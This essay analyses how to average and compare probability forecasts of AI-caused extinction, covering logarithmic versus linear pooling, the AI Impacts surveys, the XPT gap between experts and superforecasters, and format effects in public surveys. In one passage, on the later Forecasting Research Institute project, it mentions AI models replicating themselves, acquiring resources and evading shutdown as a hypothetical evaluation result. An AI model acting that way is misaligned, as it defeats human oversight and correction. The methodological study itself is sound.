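Logarithmic pooling violates the first condition, and the effect can be strange. Suppose Ann and Bob both think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe but disagree about which kind:

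| | No catastrophe | Disempowerment | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Bob | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% |

The last row is the geometric mean of each column (90%, 3% and 3%), rescaled so that the row adds up to 100%. The group's probability of catastrophe is then 6.25%, although both members put it at 10%. If Ann and Bob had been asked only about "catastrophe", the logarithmic pool would have been 10%. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling* that such a pool is defined only relative to a way of dividing up the possibilities. AI Impacts divides the future into five outcomes in one question and two in another, so logarithmic pools of the two questions could differ even if everyone's credences were the same.

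How much this counts against logarithmic pooling depends on how attractive the first condition is. Dietrich and List see practical advantages in it, since a committee can deal with one event at a time and nobody can change the group's probability for snow by adding hail to the agenda. But they find the condition implausible for artificial combinations such as "snow or wind", where the members' separate opinions on snow and on wind seem relevant too. They conclude linear pooling is justified as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as a way to reflect the group's evidence. The theorem also doesn't rule out logarithmic pooling for a single yes-or-no question considered alone, because logarithmic pooling meets both conditions in that case.

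*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives another argument for the mean. In its example, one expert gives an event a probability of 10%, another gives 1%, and the reader has no idea which to trust. If the reader thinks that exactly one expert is right and that each is equally likely to be right, the reader's own probability should be half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. The logarithmic pool, by comparison, is 3.2%.

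The argument is valid, and its premise fits two models whose assumptions can't both be true. It fits less well when hundreds of researchers have weighed much the same arguments and reached different conclusions, since each may have noticed something the others missed.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

Logarithmic pooling has the advantage that, when the members of a group learn the same evidence, the group gets the same result whether it pools their opinions before or after they update. Suppose the experts at 10% and 1% both learn of evidence that is nine times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each expert multiplies their odds by nine, so the first moves from 10% to 50% and the second from 1% to 8.3%. Pooling these new probabilities gives the same answer as pooling the original ones and then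 multiplying the pooled odds by nine.

| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| Logarithmic pool | 23.2% | 23.2% |

The order makes no difference to the logarithmic pool because multiplying every member's odds by nine multiplies their geometric mean by nine. This indifference to order is called *external Bayesianity*. Dietrich and List argue that without it, somebody could influence the group's conclusion by choosing when to disclose information. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* showed that under certain technical conditions, only the logarithmic pool has this property. Dietrich and List regard those conditions as too technical to be compelling in themselves.

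A reader who thinks that exactly one expert is right can reasonably reply that the evidence bears on which expert to trust as well as on the event. The expert at 10% considered this evidence more likely than the other expert did, in the ratio 1.8 to 1.08, so the reader should raise that expert's weight from 50% to 62.5%. The weighted mean of the updated probabilities, 50% and 8.3%, is then 34.4%, the same as pooling first. Linear pooling therefore depends on the order only if the weights stay fixed. Survey organisers keep them fixed by counting every respondent equally every year.

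Neither pool is right when people have separate evidence. Suppose three researchers all start at 1%, each makes an independent discovery, and each moves to 10%. Both pools give 10%, but a person who knew all three discoveries would give a much higher probability. Each discovery multiplied the odds by 11, so together they raise the odds from 1/99 to 1,331/99, a probability of 93%. If the three had instead started at 50% and come down to 10%, the combined evidence would imply a probability of only 0.14%. For separate evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities and correcting for the starting point, which surveys of AI researchers don't ask about. Most of the arguments about AI risk are public, so assuming shared evidence is probably closer to the truth, but it is hard to say how close.

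Pettigrew and Weisberg also describe a case with separate evidence where the ordinary mean does well. Their example uses a coin, but a machine works equally well. Suppose one engineer watches 100 test runs and sees one failure, while another watches 100 different runs and sees 19. Going by their own data, they put the probability that the next run will fail at about 1% and 19%. Together they have seen 20 failures in 200 runs, so someone with all the data would say about 10%. That is the mean of their probabilities, whereas the logarithmic pool is 4.6%. The example depends on both engineers having samples of the same size from the same process, and no such samples exist for AI catastrophes.

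### Answers of exactly 0%

The standard objection to logarithmic pooling is that one answer of 0% overrides all the others. Odds of 0 make the product of the odds 0, so the group's probability is 0 even if a thousand other people answered 50%. Similarly, one answer of 100% makes the group's probability 100%. Dietrich and List exclude both cases by defining the method, which they call geometric pooling, only for people who give every possible outcome a probability above 0.

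The middle 90% of the researchers' answers starts at 0%, so at least about 66 of the 1,321 must have answered 0%. At least one answered 100%. Together, these answers make the logarithmic pool undefined, because the geometric mean is zero for both catastrophe and no catastrophe, and two zeros can't be rescaled to add up to 100%.

A zero should sometimes have this power. Suppose a coin is tossed twice, you see that the first toss is heads, and a friend sees that the second is tails. You give zero probability to every sequence that begins with tails, and your friend gives zero to every sequence that ends with heads. Geometric pooling over the four sequences leaves only heads-then-tails, which is correct, whereas linear pooling keeps sequences that one of you has ruled out. In *Support for geometric pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart generalise this to people who start from the same probabilities,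 learn different things and announce their new opinions. Under certain assumptions, geometric pooling then gives the same result as updating on everyone's information. Pettigrew and Weisberg object that other methods do so too, and that if your friend tells you the probability of every sequence, you can work out what your friend saw and don't need to pool.

Researchers who answer 0% for human extinction have not seen the second toss. Taken literally, they are so certain that no evidence could change their minds, since multiplying odds of zero by anything leaves zero. Most of them probably mean that the probability is too small to bother with. Analysts who want a logarithmic pool therefore replace the zeros with a small number or leave them out. The results depend heavily on which they do. Here is the logarithmic pool of the five answers if the lowest is 0% instead of 0.1%:

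| Treatment of the 0% answer | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|
| Keep it | 0% |
| Replace it with one in a billion | 0.4% |
| Replace it with 0.001% | 2.5% |
| Replace it with 0.1% | 6.1% |
| Leave it out | 15.7% |

The ordinary mean is 23.2% whether the lowest answer is 0% or 0.1%. Leaving out the zero is the worst way to handle it, because that removes the most sceptical respondent and raises the result. The value substituted for 0% matters less in a large survey, but it still matters. If 5% of respondents answer 0%, lowering the substitute from 0.1% to one in a billion roughly halves the pooled odds.

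The ordinary mean has the opposite weakness. It hardly distinguishes someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand from someone who puts it at one in a billion, although the second person claims to be far more certain. There is reason to prefer log-odds if the sceptics' exact figures carry information, but reason to avoid log-odds if respondents choose tiny numbers carelessly.

### Scoring rules and track records

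One way to choose between the pools is to decide how to score forecasters. A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a penalty once the outcome is known, and it is *proper* if honest forecasts have the lowest expected penalty. For a forecast of p, the quadratic rule's penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The logarithmic rule's penalties are −ln p and −ln(1 − p), respectively.

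*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) proves that, under a technical condition, every proper scoring rule has a matching pool, which gives the largest guaranteed improvement on the experts' average penalty. The improvement is the same whichever outcome occurs. Linear pooling matches the quadratic rule, and logarithmic pooling matches the logarithmic rule. The table shows this for the group with credences of 1%, 1% and 40%.

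| Scoring rule | Pooled forecast | Improvement if the event happens | Improvement if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 14% (linear) | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Quadratic | 3.9% (logarithmic) | −0.150 | 0.052 |
| Logarithmic | 14% (linear) | 1.409 | 0.026 |
| Logarithmic | 3.9% (logarithmic) | 0.137 | 0.137 |

Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of 14% is certain to beat the three members' average penalty by 0.034, while a forecast of 3.9% could do worse than the average. Under the logarithmic rule, both forecasts are certain to beat the average, 3.9% by 0.137 and 14% by at least 0.026.

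The theorem explains why people disagree about pooling, but they still have to choose a penalty. Suppose a catastrophe happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%. The quadratic penalties are 0.98 and 0.9998, so the quadratic rule penalizes the two forecasters almost equally. The logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. People who think the second forecaster made a much worse mistake should prefer the logarithmic rule, and therefore the average of log-odds.

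Defenders of the geometric mean of odds also point to its track record. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that logarithmic pooling often outperforms linear pooling, citing a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, who pooled forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the average quadratic penalty was 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the ordinary mean.

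The Metaculus result is less impressive than it looks, because the geometric mean of the bare probabilities did even better, at 0.114, though its averages for an event and its opposite generally don't add up to 100%. This mean is always lower than the other two unless everyone agrees, and Metaculus users tended to overestimate how often events would happen. Part of the advantage may therefore come from lowering forecasts that were too high. Evidence from other fields is also mixed. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that linear pooling is the most common method in areas such as meteorology and medical diagnosis, and that it frequently beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit past data too closely.

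None of these records includes an extinction, and a method that does well on elections and wars could do badly on risks that have never materialised. The records give a modest reason to prefer log-odds for forecasting, but they are irrelevant to describing what researchers think. The ordinary mean is acceptable for that, as long as readers know it is a mean of probabilities and see the median next to it.

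### Whether the mean has changed since 2022

If the answers are read literally, "the mean credence of those who answered was 16.2%" is true once the type of mean is specified. If the answers share a distortion, the figure describes only the answers, and we can't even be sure that the mean credence is above the median. The five answers in the example have a median of 5%, but their averages on the scales in the first table range from 0.4% to 65.1%, and any of those scales could be the undistorted one.

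Comparisons between groups need the same care. The summit attendees had a higher mean than the researchers, but their answers do not dominate the researchers' answers, because some researchers answered 100% and no attendee went above 95%. The order of the means could reverse if the percentage scale were distorted so that most differences in credence lay near the very top. That is far-fetched, and a more serious obstacle is that the two groups answered different questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the researchers' 16.2% with an audience mean of 50.5%, which requires a further assumption because the audience chose from ranges of percentages.

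The survey data are too imprecise to show that the researchers' mean has barely moved since 2022. It rose from 15.7% to 16.2% for the general question and fell from 20.5% to 19.4% for the control question. Grace and colleagues call the results for these two questions very similar in both years. But the 2022 groups were small, and the published standard deviations give a standard error for the change of about 1.9 points for the general question and 2.3 for the control question. Among all researchers like those who responded, the general question's mean could therefore have fallen by three points or risen by four.

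The outcomes question had much larger groups, and its mean fell from 14% to 9%. We can rule out chance without knowing this question's standard deviations, because answers between 0% and 100% with mean m have a standard deviation of at most √[m(100 − m)], which occurs when everybody answers either 0% or 100%. That maximum is 34.7 points for a mean of 14 and 28.6 for a mean of 9. With 559 and 2,704 respondents, the standard error of the change is at most 1.6 points, so a fall of 5 points is at least three standard errors. The claim that the mean barely changed therefore holds only for the general and control questions, not the outcomes question.

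The mean probability can stay the same while averages on other scales change. If three people's answers moved from 1%, 1% and 40% to 14% each, their mean would not change, but their logarithmic pool would more than triple. Better evidence of stability is that several measures of the answers changed little. For the general question, the standard deviation was almost as steady as the median and the interquartile range, at 22.1 points in 2022 and 23 in 2023. If the whole distribution of answers stayed the same, so did every average, even if all the answers were distorted in the same way.

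A similar test applies to the fall on the outcomes question. If the 2022 answers dominate the 2023 answers, the average fell on every scale. The share of respondents answering 10% or more fell between the two surveys, as dominance requires. Anyone with both sets of answers could check the remaining thresholds.

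## The eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters

AI Impacts surveyed one profession. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked two groups the same questions, specialists in threats to humanity and people with a record of accurate forecasting, and had them argue for months. At the end, the AI specialists' median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the forecasters' median of 0.38%.

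The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. *Superforecasters* are people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly about political and economic events a year or two ahead. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters among the 169 participants. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, reverses these two numbers, but that must be a mistake because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The experts studied various risks, and only about 30 of them specialised in AI.

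In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in teams that mixed the two. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and revised its own. "Extinction" included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. A separate question covered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

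Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, so the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters and scored higher the more accurate they were. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. These rewards gave participants reasons to think hard and to understand their opponents, but only an indirect reason to report their own credences exactly.

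In the *International Journal of Forecasting* version of *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the debate hardly narrowed the gap because neither side materially changed the other's views. They also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about its long-run risks.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On four AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, against 9.7% for superforecasters. But short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run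 risk, so these results do little to show whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth.

The experts were also an unusual sample. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Below, "experts" means the ones who took part.

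### Four ways to state the gap

If we take the medians literally, we can compare them in several ways:

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the probabilities of extinction | 3 / 0.38 | 7.9 |
| Ratio of the odds of extinction | (3/97) / (0.38/99.62) | 8.1 |
| Difference | 3 − 0.38 | 2.6 percentage points |
| Ratio of the probabilities of no extinction | 99.62 / 97 | 1.03 |

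All four results are meaningful on the literal reading. "Extinction" here means extinction caused by AI. Which result to use depends on what the reader wants to know.

The odds ratio measures how much evidence separates the two views. Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads. Three heads in a row are eight times as likely if it has two heads, so seeing them multiplies the odds that it does by eight. Evidence about AI of roughly that strength would move the median superforecaster to the median expert's probability. The same evidence would move someone from 50% to 89%.

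The two ratios of probabilities measure how strongly each outcome would support one forecast over the other. Suppose a reader thinks the right probability is either 3% or 0.38% and considers them equally likely. Extinction would favour 3% by a factor of 7.9, but no one would be alive to use that evidence. Survival until 2100 would favour 0.38% by a factor of only 1.03, raising the reader's confidence in that figure from 50% to 50.7%. Multiplying 7.9 by 1.03 gives the odds ratio of 8.1.

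The ratio of 1.03 is the relevant one for somebody planning a library that will open in 2100, and the disagreement hardly matters to them. The difference is more useful to somebody considering a measure that would eliminate the risk, because in 1,000 futures the measure would prevent 30 extinctions on the experts' figure and about four on the superforecasters'.

Even the ratio of 7.9 is slightly arbitrary. Since 88 is even, the superforecasters' median is the average of the two middle answers, which must add up to about 0.76%. If they were 0.25% and 0.5%, for example, their average would round to 0.38%, but their geometric mean would be 0.35%, and the ratio would be 8.5.

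### Where the groups disagree most

The choice of measure matters more when comparing one disagreement with another. Here are the medians for each date, which Hadshar published:

| AI risk | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 | 1.07 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.62 |
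| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 | 0.34 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 | 4.27 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.87 |

For later dates, the ratio between the groups' forecasts is smaller, but the difference in percentage points is larger. Karger and colleagues write that specialists were more pessimistic "especially on long-run threats" from AI. If that compares long-run with short-run threats, it is true of the differences and false of the ratios. The ratio is larger for extinction by 2100 than for catastrophe by 2100, but the difference is smaller. Karger mentioned both measures to Rodriguez and Harris.

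The 2023 announcement was more careful, saying that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI "in percentage point terms". As a ratio, the eightfold gap on AI barely stands out. The nuclear experts' median for extinction by nuclear war was about 0.5%, roughly seven times the superforecasters' 0.07%.

A survey after the tournament raises the same problem. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound change, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Did agreeing about when such AI arrives bring the groups closer? The ratio fell from about 9 to 6, but the difference rose from 1.8 points to 5. (The new question also covered extinction from any cause, which complicates the comparison.)

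How successful persuasion appears also depends on the measure. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Karger gives the concerned group's probability of an AI catastrophe as 25% and the sceptics' as 0.1%, a ratio of 250. The sceptics said they would raise their probability to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If the concerned group stayed at 25%, the gap in percentage points would shrink by less than 4%, but the ratio would fall from 250 to 25. I would not call that a failure of persuasion, and describing it as "little convergence" would hide the change in the ratio.

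### If the answers are distorted

Suppose each answer is a fixed power of the credence behind it, r = cᵏ. If k is below 1, people inflate small probabilities, and if k is above 1, they shrink them. Write E for the median expert and S for the median superforecaster. Then

r(E) / r(S) = [c(E) / c(S)]ᵏ,

so the ratio of their credences is 7.9 to the power 1/k.

| k | Expert's credence | Superforecaster's credence | Ratio |
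|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.09% | 0.0014% | 62 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| 2 | 17% | 6.2% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 31% | 16% | 2.0 |

The simplest distortion is one where answers are a power function of credences, because equal ratios of credences then always produce equal ratios of answers. With other distortions, an eightfold ratio between answers could reflect a different ratio of credences near 1% than near 10%.

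The bottom rows are hard to believe, because someone who had spent months discussing extinction and thought the chance was one in six would not type 0.38%. The top row is more plausible, since people may struggle to express very small probabilities as percentages. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events, and that most evidence about forecasting methods comes from questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%. So if both groups distort their credences in the same way, the real ratio is more likely to be above eight than far below it.

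However, the two groups may distort their answers differently, because superforecasters have much more practice with probabilities. If superforecasters answer literally and experts have a k of 1/2, the median expert's credence is 0.09%, lower than the median superforecaster's. Any k below about 0.63 for the experts would reverse the order.

The tournament offers some evidence against the idea that experts inflate every small probability. The experts' median probability of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, was about 0.004%, and the superforecasters' was almost the same. Inflation should have made the experts' median higher here too, unless they happened to be less worried about asteroids. But participants could start from scientists' estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. An expert could do that accurately and still inflate a probability when there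 are no such estimates to start from.

### Answers across eleven orders of magnitude

The medians don't show how widely forecasts varied within each group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib* makes the individual forecasts public under anonymous IDs. Among superforecasters, the highest answer for AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Seven of the 163 participants who answered the question gave exactly 0, six of them superforecasters. The AI experts varied less. All but two of the 29 gave answers between roughly 0.1% and near certainty, and the other two were far lower.

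The lowest answer above zero for the chance of extinction by AI was about one in 100 billion, which is roughly the chance of tossing 36 or 37 heads in a row with a fair coin. No track record can show that a person distinguishes well between probabilities this small, because even testing forecasts of one in a million would take millions of forecasts.

A factor of 100 billion is eleven orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. Counting this way treats the step from one in 100 billion to one in ten billion as equal to the step from 1% to 10%. Nine of the eleven steps lie below 1%. But in percentage points, the lower half of the superforecasters' answers span less than half a point.

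The logarithmic scale suits a reader who cares about the ratios between credences, but it assumes that those ratios are real and that the answers preserve them. If r = cᵏ, then

log r = k log c,

so eleven orders of magnitude in the answers correspond to 11/k in the credences. With k = 1/2, there would be 22. The number eleven therefore doesn't survive even this simple distortion. A comparison of spreads does, as long as everyone has the same k, because dividing both spreads by k leaves the larger one larger. Under a distortion of a different shape, this comparison can fail as well.

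The choice of scale can also reverse a finding about spread. On the logarithmic scale, the middle half of the superforecasters' answers was more spread out for 2030 than for 2100. If people are coherent, the full range in percentage points can't be wider for 2030. Nobody's answer for 2030 should be higher than their answer for 2100, and anyone who put 0 for 2100 should also put 0 for 2030.

Zero has no logarithm, so analysts have to remove or replace answers of 0 before measuring the spread, as they do before averaging log-odds. The superforecasters' median is the same whichever tiny number replaces the zeros.

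### Whether the experts are more worried

The claim that the experts are more worried than the superforecasters depends on the order of their answers, not the ratio between them. The middle AI expert answered 3%. The two middle superforecasters' answers add up to about 0.76%, so neither is above that. If everyone's answers distort their confidence in the same order-preserving way, the middle expert is still more confident of extinction than either of those superforecasters.

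Saying that the experts are more worried *on average* requires more. For it to hold under every shared distortion, the experts' answers must stochastically dominate the superforecasters'. What is known about the answers supports this over part of the range:

- Between 0.00002% and about 0.1%, dominance holds. At least a tenth of superforecasters answered less than 0.00002%, so no more than 90% of them can be above any threshold in this range, compared with about 93% of the AI experts.
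- Between 0.76% and 3%, it holds again. Fewer than half the superforecasters are above any threshold in this range, while 15 of the 29 experts, or 52%, answered 3% or more.
- At the very top, it could fail. Both groups include very high answers, and a single superforecaster above the highest expert would be enough to break dominance.

Anyone can complete the check by sorting the public forecasts. If the only exception were one extreme superforecaster, the experts' mean credence would still be higher unless the distortion compressed most differences in credence into the top of the scale.

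Neither the claim about medians nor the claim about averages survives personal distortion.

### AI against nuclear war

Everyone in the tournament answered questions about both AI and nuclear war, so their answers could show how many participants think AI is the more likely cause of extinction. That count would stay the same even if each participant stretched or compressed the probability scale in their own way.

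Superforecasters gave nuclear war a higher median probability than AI for catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%) but a lower one for extinction (0.074% against 0.38%). Hadshar describes their extinction risk from AI as roughly an order of magnitude larger than that from nuclear war, but the published medians differ by a factor of five for 2100 and three for 2050. These ratios depend on reading the stated probabilities literally.

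A higher median for AI doesn't even mean that most people rank AI higher. Take three people with these probabilities of extinction:

| | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bob | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Cat | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Median | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The median for AI is twice as high, yet Ann and Cat both think nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction.

If the same 88 superforecasters answered both extinction questions, their medians imply only that at least one of them considered extinction from AI more likely than extinction from nuclear war. At least 44 gave AI 0.38% or more. At least 45 gave nuclear war 0.148% or less, because the two middle answers add up to 0.148%. Those groups add up to 89, but there are only 88 forecasters, so at least one person is in both. With these medians, the number who considered AI the likelier cause could be anywhere from one to 88.

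The institute's published summaries give medians, but the IDs in the public data make it possible to count exactly how many people rated nuclear extinction as more likely than AI extinction, and how many rated it as less likely. The count should use each person's final forecasts and list ties separately, because anyone who put 0 for both has not said which they think is more likely. Eight superforecasters put 0 for nuclear extinction and six put 0 for AI extinction.

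According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants in the tournament who gave higher probabilities for AI risks also tended to give higher ones for nuclear and biological risks. They may see the world as more fragile, which is one explanation Karger considers. But the same pattern would appear if some people inflate all small probabilities. Counting how many participants rank AI above nuclear war removes that kind of inflation.

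## Percentages against "1 in X": one public survey, two formats

The XPT's organisers also put their extinction questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The graduates answered in percentages, giving a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' medians (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%). Karger recalled, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, first wondering whether the institute had learned anything by asking superforecasters and experts.

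The organisers then asked the same group again in a different format. They first showed respondents ten events with their probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Fall |
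|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The tournament's report gives 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, and Karger gave the same two figures in the interview. Some later accounts mistakenly give 1 in 30 million as the new figure for extinction from any cause.

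### Two answers, one belief

Nobody can have a credence of both 2% and 1 in 30 million in the same statement at the same time. So unless people changed their minds between the two surveys, the literal reading is wrong for at least one set of answers, and possibly both.

Some respondents may have changed their minds, but that is unlikely to be the main explanation. Learning how often lightning kills people gives respondents a sense of what a small probability looks like, but no evidence about AI. Karger suspects that people who give a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. If so, the examples changed the numbers respondents used to express their beliefs without changing the beliefs themselves.

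Read literally, an answer of 2% makes extinction by AI 6,000 times as likely as a given person's death by lightning, while an answer of 1 in 30 million makes it 100 times less likely. Most people could probably say which of these is closer to what they think without using any numbers. The follow-up survey came close to asking for this comparison, because it showed respondents a list that included lightning. That is a reason to take the lower figures seriously.

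The results in both formats support the claim that at least half of respondents think extinction by 2100 is less likely than not, provided that their answers fall on the same side of 50% as their credences. Any claim about *how* unlikely they think it is depends on the format.

### How many people changed their answers

A 750,000-fold fall in the median sounds like a 750,000-fold fall in the typical person's answer, but the two can come apart. Here are five invented respondents:

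| | Percentage | "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1% | 1 in 100 million |
| Bob | 1% | 1 in 50 million |
| Cat | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Dan | 20% | 1 in 5 |
| Eve | 25% | 1 in 4 |

The median falls from 5% to 1 in 15 million, as it did in the survey, but only Cat moved from a substantial figure to a tiny one. Dan and Eve gave the same answer in both formats, and Ann and Bob had already given 1%, the lowest whole percentage above zero.

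The American public's answers do seem to split like this. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes an earlier US survey it ran about extinction from AI by 2100, in which the most common answer was around 1% and the median was around 15%. When many people's answers cluster at the bottom and many others spread out far above them, the median can fall in the range between, where there are few answers. A modest number of people switching groups will then move it a long way.

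So the graduates' medians don't show whether nearly everyone's answer collapsed or only some people's did. Pairing each person's two answers would show it.

### Looking for a function that links the formats

Suppose that answers are not literal reports of credence, but that each format distorts credence in the same way for everyone. Percentages would then be one increasing function of credence and "1 in X" answers another, so some increasing function would convert percentages into "1 in X" answers. Rankings would therefore stay the same across formats even though levels change.

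The published medians keep their order, with extinction from any cause above extinction by AI in both formats. This is weak support, because extinction by AI is one way of going extinct, so any coherent person has to rank the two that way. Comparing AI with nuclear war would be a better test, but the graduates' median percentage was 2% for both, so the medians have no order that the other format could preserve or reverse. That test would require counting the individuals who ranked AI above nuclear war in each format.

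A more demanding test is to guess the shape of the function. Psychologists often model distorted probabilities with a straight line in log-odds:

new log-odds = γ × old log-odds + τ.

The number γ stretches or compresses the scale, and τ shifts every answer up or down. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) describes this linear log-odds function as widely used to compensate for distortion in individual forecasts. We can fit a simple version to the medians for extinction from any cause and see whether it predicts the AI median. In natural log-odds, 5% is −2.94, 1 in 15 million is −16.52, and 2% is −3.89.

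- *Stretch only* (τ = 0). Getting from −2.94 to −16.52 requires γ = 5.61. The same stretch takes −3.89 to −21.84, or about 1 in 3 billion. The actual AI median was 1 in 30 million, so the prediction is about 100 times too low.
- *Shift only* (γ = 1). Getting from 5% to 1 in 15 million means dividing the odds by about 790,000. Doing the same to 2% gives 1 in 39 million, which is close to the actual figure.

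The stretch-only line treats an event and its complement symmetrically and leaves 50% unchanged. It fails badly, because the AI median would have had to be about 4.4% instead of 2% for it to hold, and that difference is too large to come from rounding.

The shift-only line seems to work for small answers but fails for larger ones. It turns 50% into 1 in 790,000 and 90% into 1 in 88,000, yet the respondents had just read that a coin lands tails 1 time in 2, and presumably all of them would have called that 50% in the first survey. A line with both a stretch and a shift still turns 50% into about 1 in 1.7 million. Its fit to the medians isn't a test either, because a line with two unknowns fits any two pairs of medians exactly.

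I find it easier to believe that some people changed their answers enormously between formats, while others hardly changed them, than that everyone's answers followed one shared function. A single curve could pass through all three points, but it would have to rise gently between 2% and 5%, where the answers in both formats roughly double, and then climb from 1 in 15 million to 1 in 2 between 5% and 50%.

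The assumption that each person's function increases may also fail. If Karger is right that people don't distinguish 2% from 1 in 300,000, different credences at the bottom of the scale produce the same percentage. In the "1 in X" format, a bigger X means a smaller chance, which can confuse people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), citing experiments by Woloshin and colleagues and by Cuite and colleagues, warns that readers may take 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who makes that mistake when *writing* answers puts the hazards in reverse order, so even comparisons between that person's own answers fail.

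Asking for "x in 100,000" avoids the reversal, because a bigger x always means a bigger risk. But the smallest whole-number answer above zero is 1 in 100,000, which is 150 times the graduates' second median for extinction from any cause.

### The response format and the examples

Between the two surveys the organisers changed the response format and added a list of examples. They were also asking people who had answered before. Separating the format from the examples would take four randomly chosen groups:

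| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | the first survey | lightning shown as 0.0003% |
| "1 in X" | a blank to fill in | the follow-up survey |

The two surveys fill opposite corners of this table, so the difference between them can't be divided between its possible causes.

There are reasons to expect the format alone to affect people's answers. People see percentages in weather forecasts and election coverage, where most of the interesting numbers are between 5% and 95%, and they see "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* says that for probabilities below 1%, frequencies may work better than percentages, which need decimals in that range. Somebody who thinks in whole percentages can't give an answer between 0% and 1%.

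The examples probably affected people's answers too. Researchers on risk communication call a list of hazards arranged by probability a *risk ladder*. In a 1994 experiment on radon and asbestos, Sandman, Weinstein and Miller found that people felt more threatened by a hazard placed higher on the ladder, even when the risk was the same. The Forecasting Research Institute saw something similar when it surveyed the public again with the lowest examples removed. Karger reports that several respondents chose the lowest number offered.

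Karger thinks those respondents may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. On the second interpretation, their answer means "at the bottom of your list", and whoever wrote the list chose the number. Both of the graduates' medians, 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, are within a factor of three of the chance that a newborn becomes president, which is suspicious.

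Examples can also make people more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez reasoned that fatal stings are probably more common and raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000. This is one person answering one question, and the example helped because stings and lightning are comparable causes of death. The survey's respondents had no similar way to use the lightning figure to estimate the chance of human extinction.

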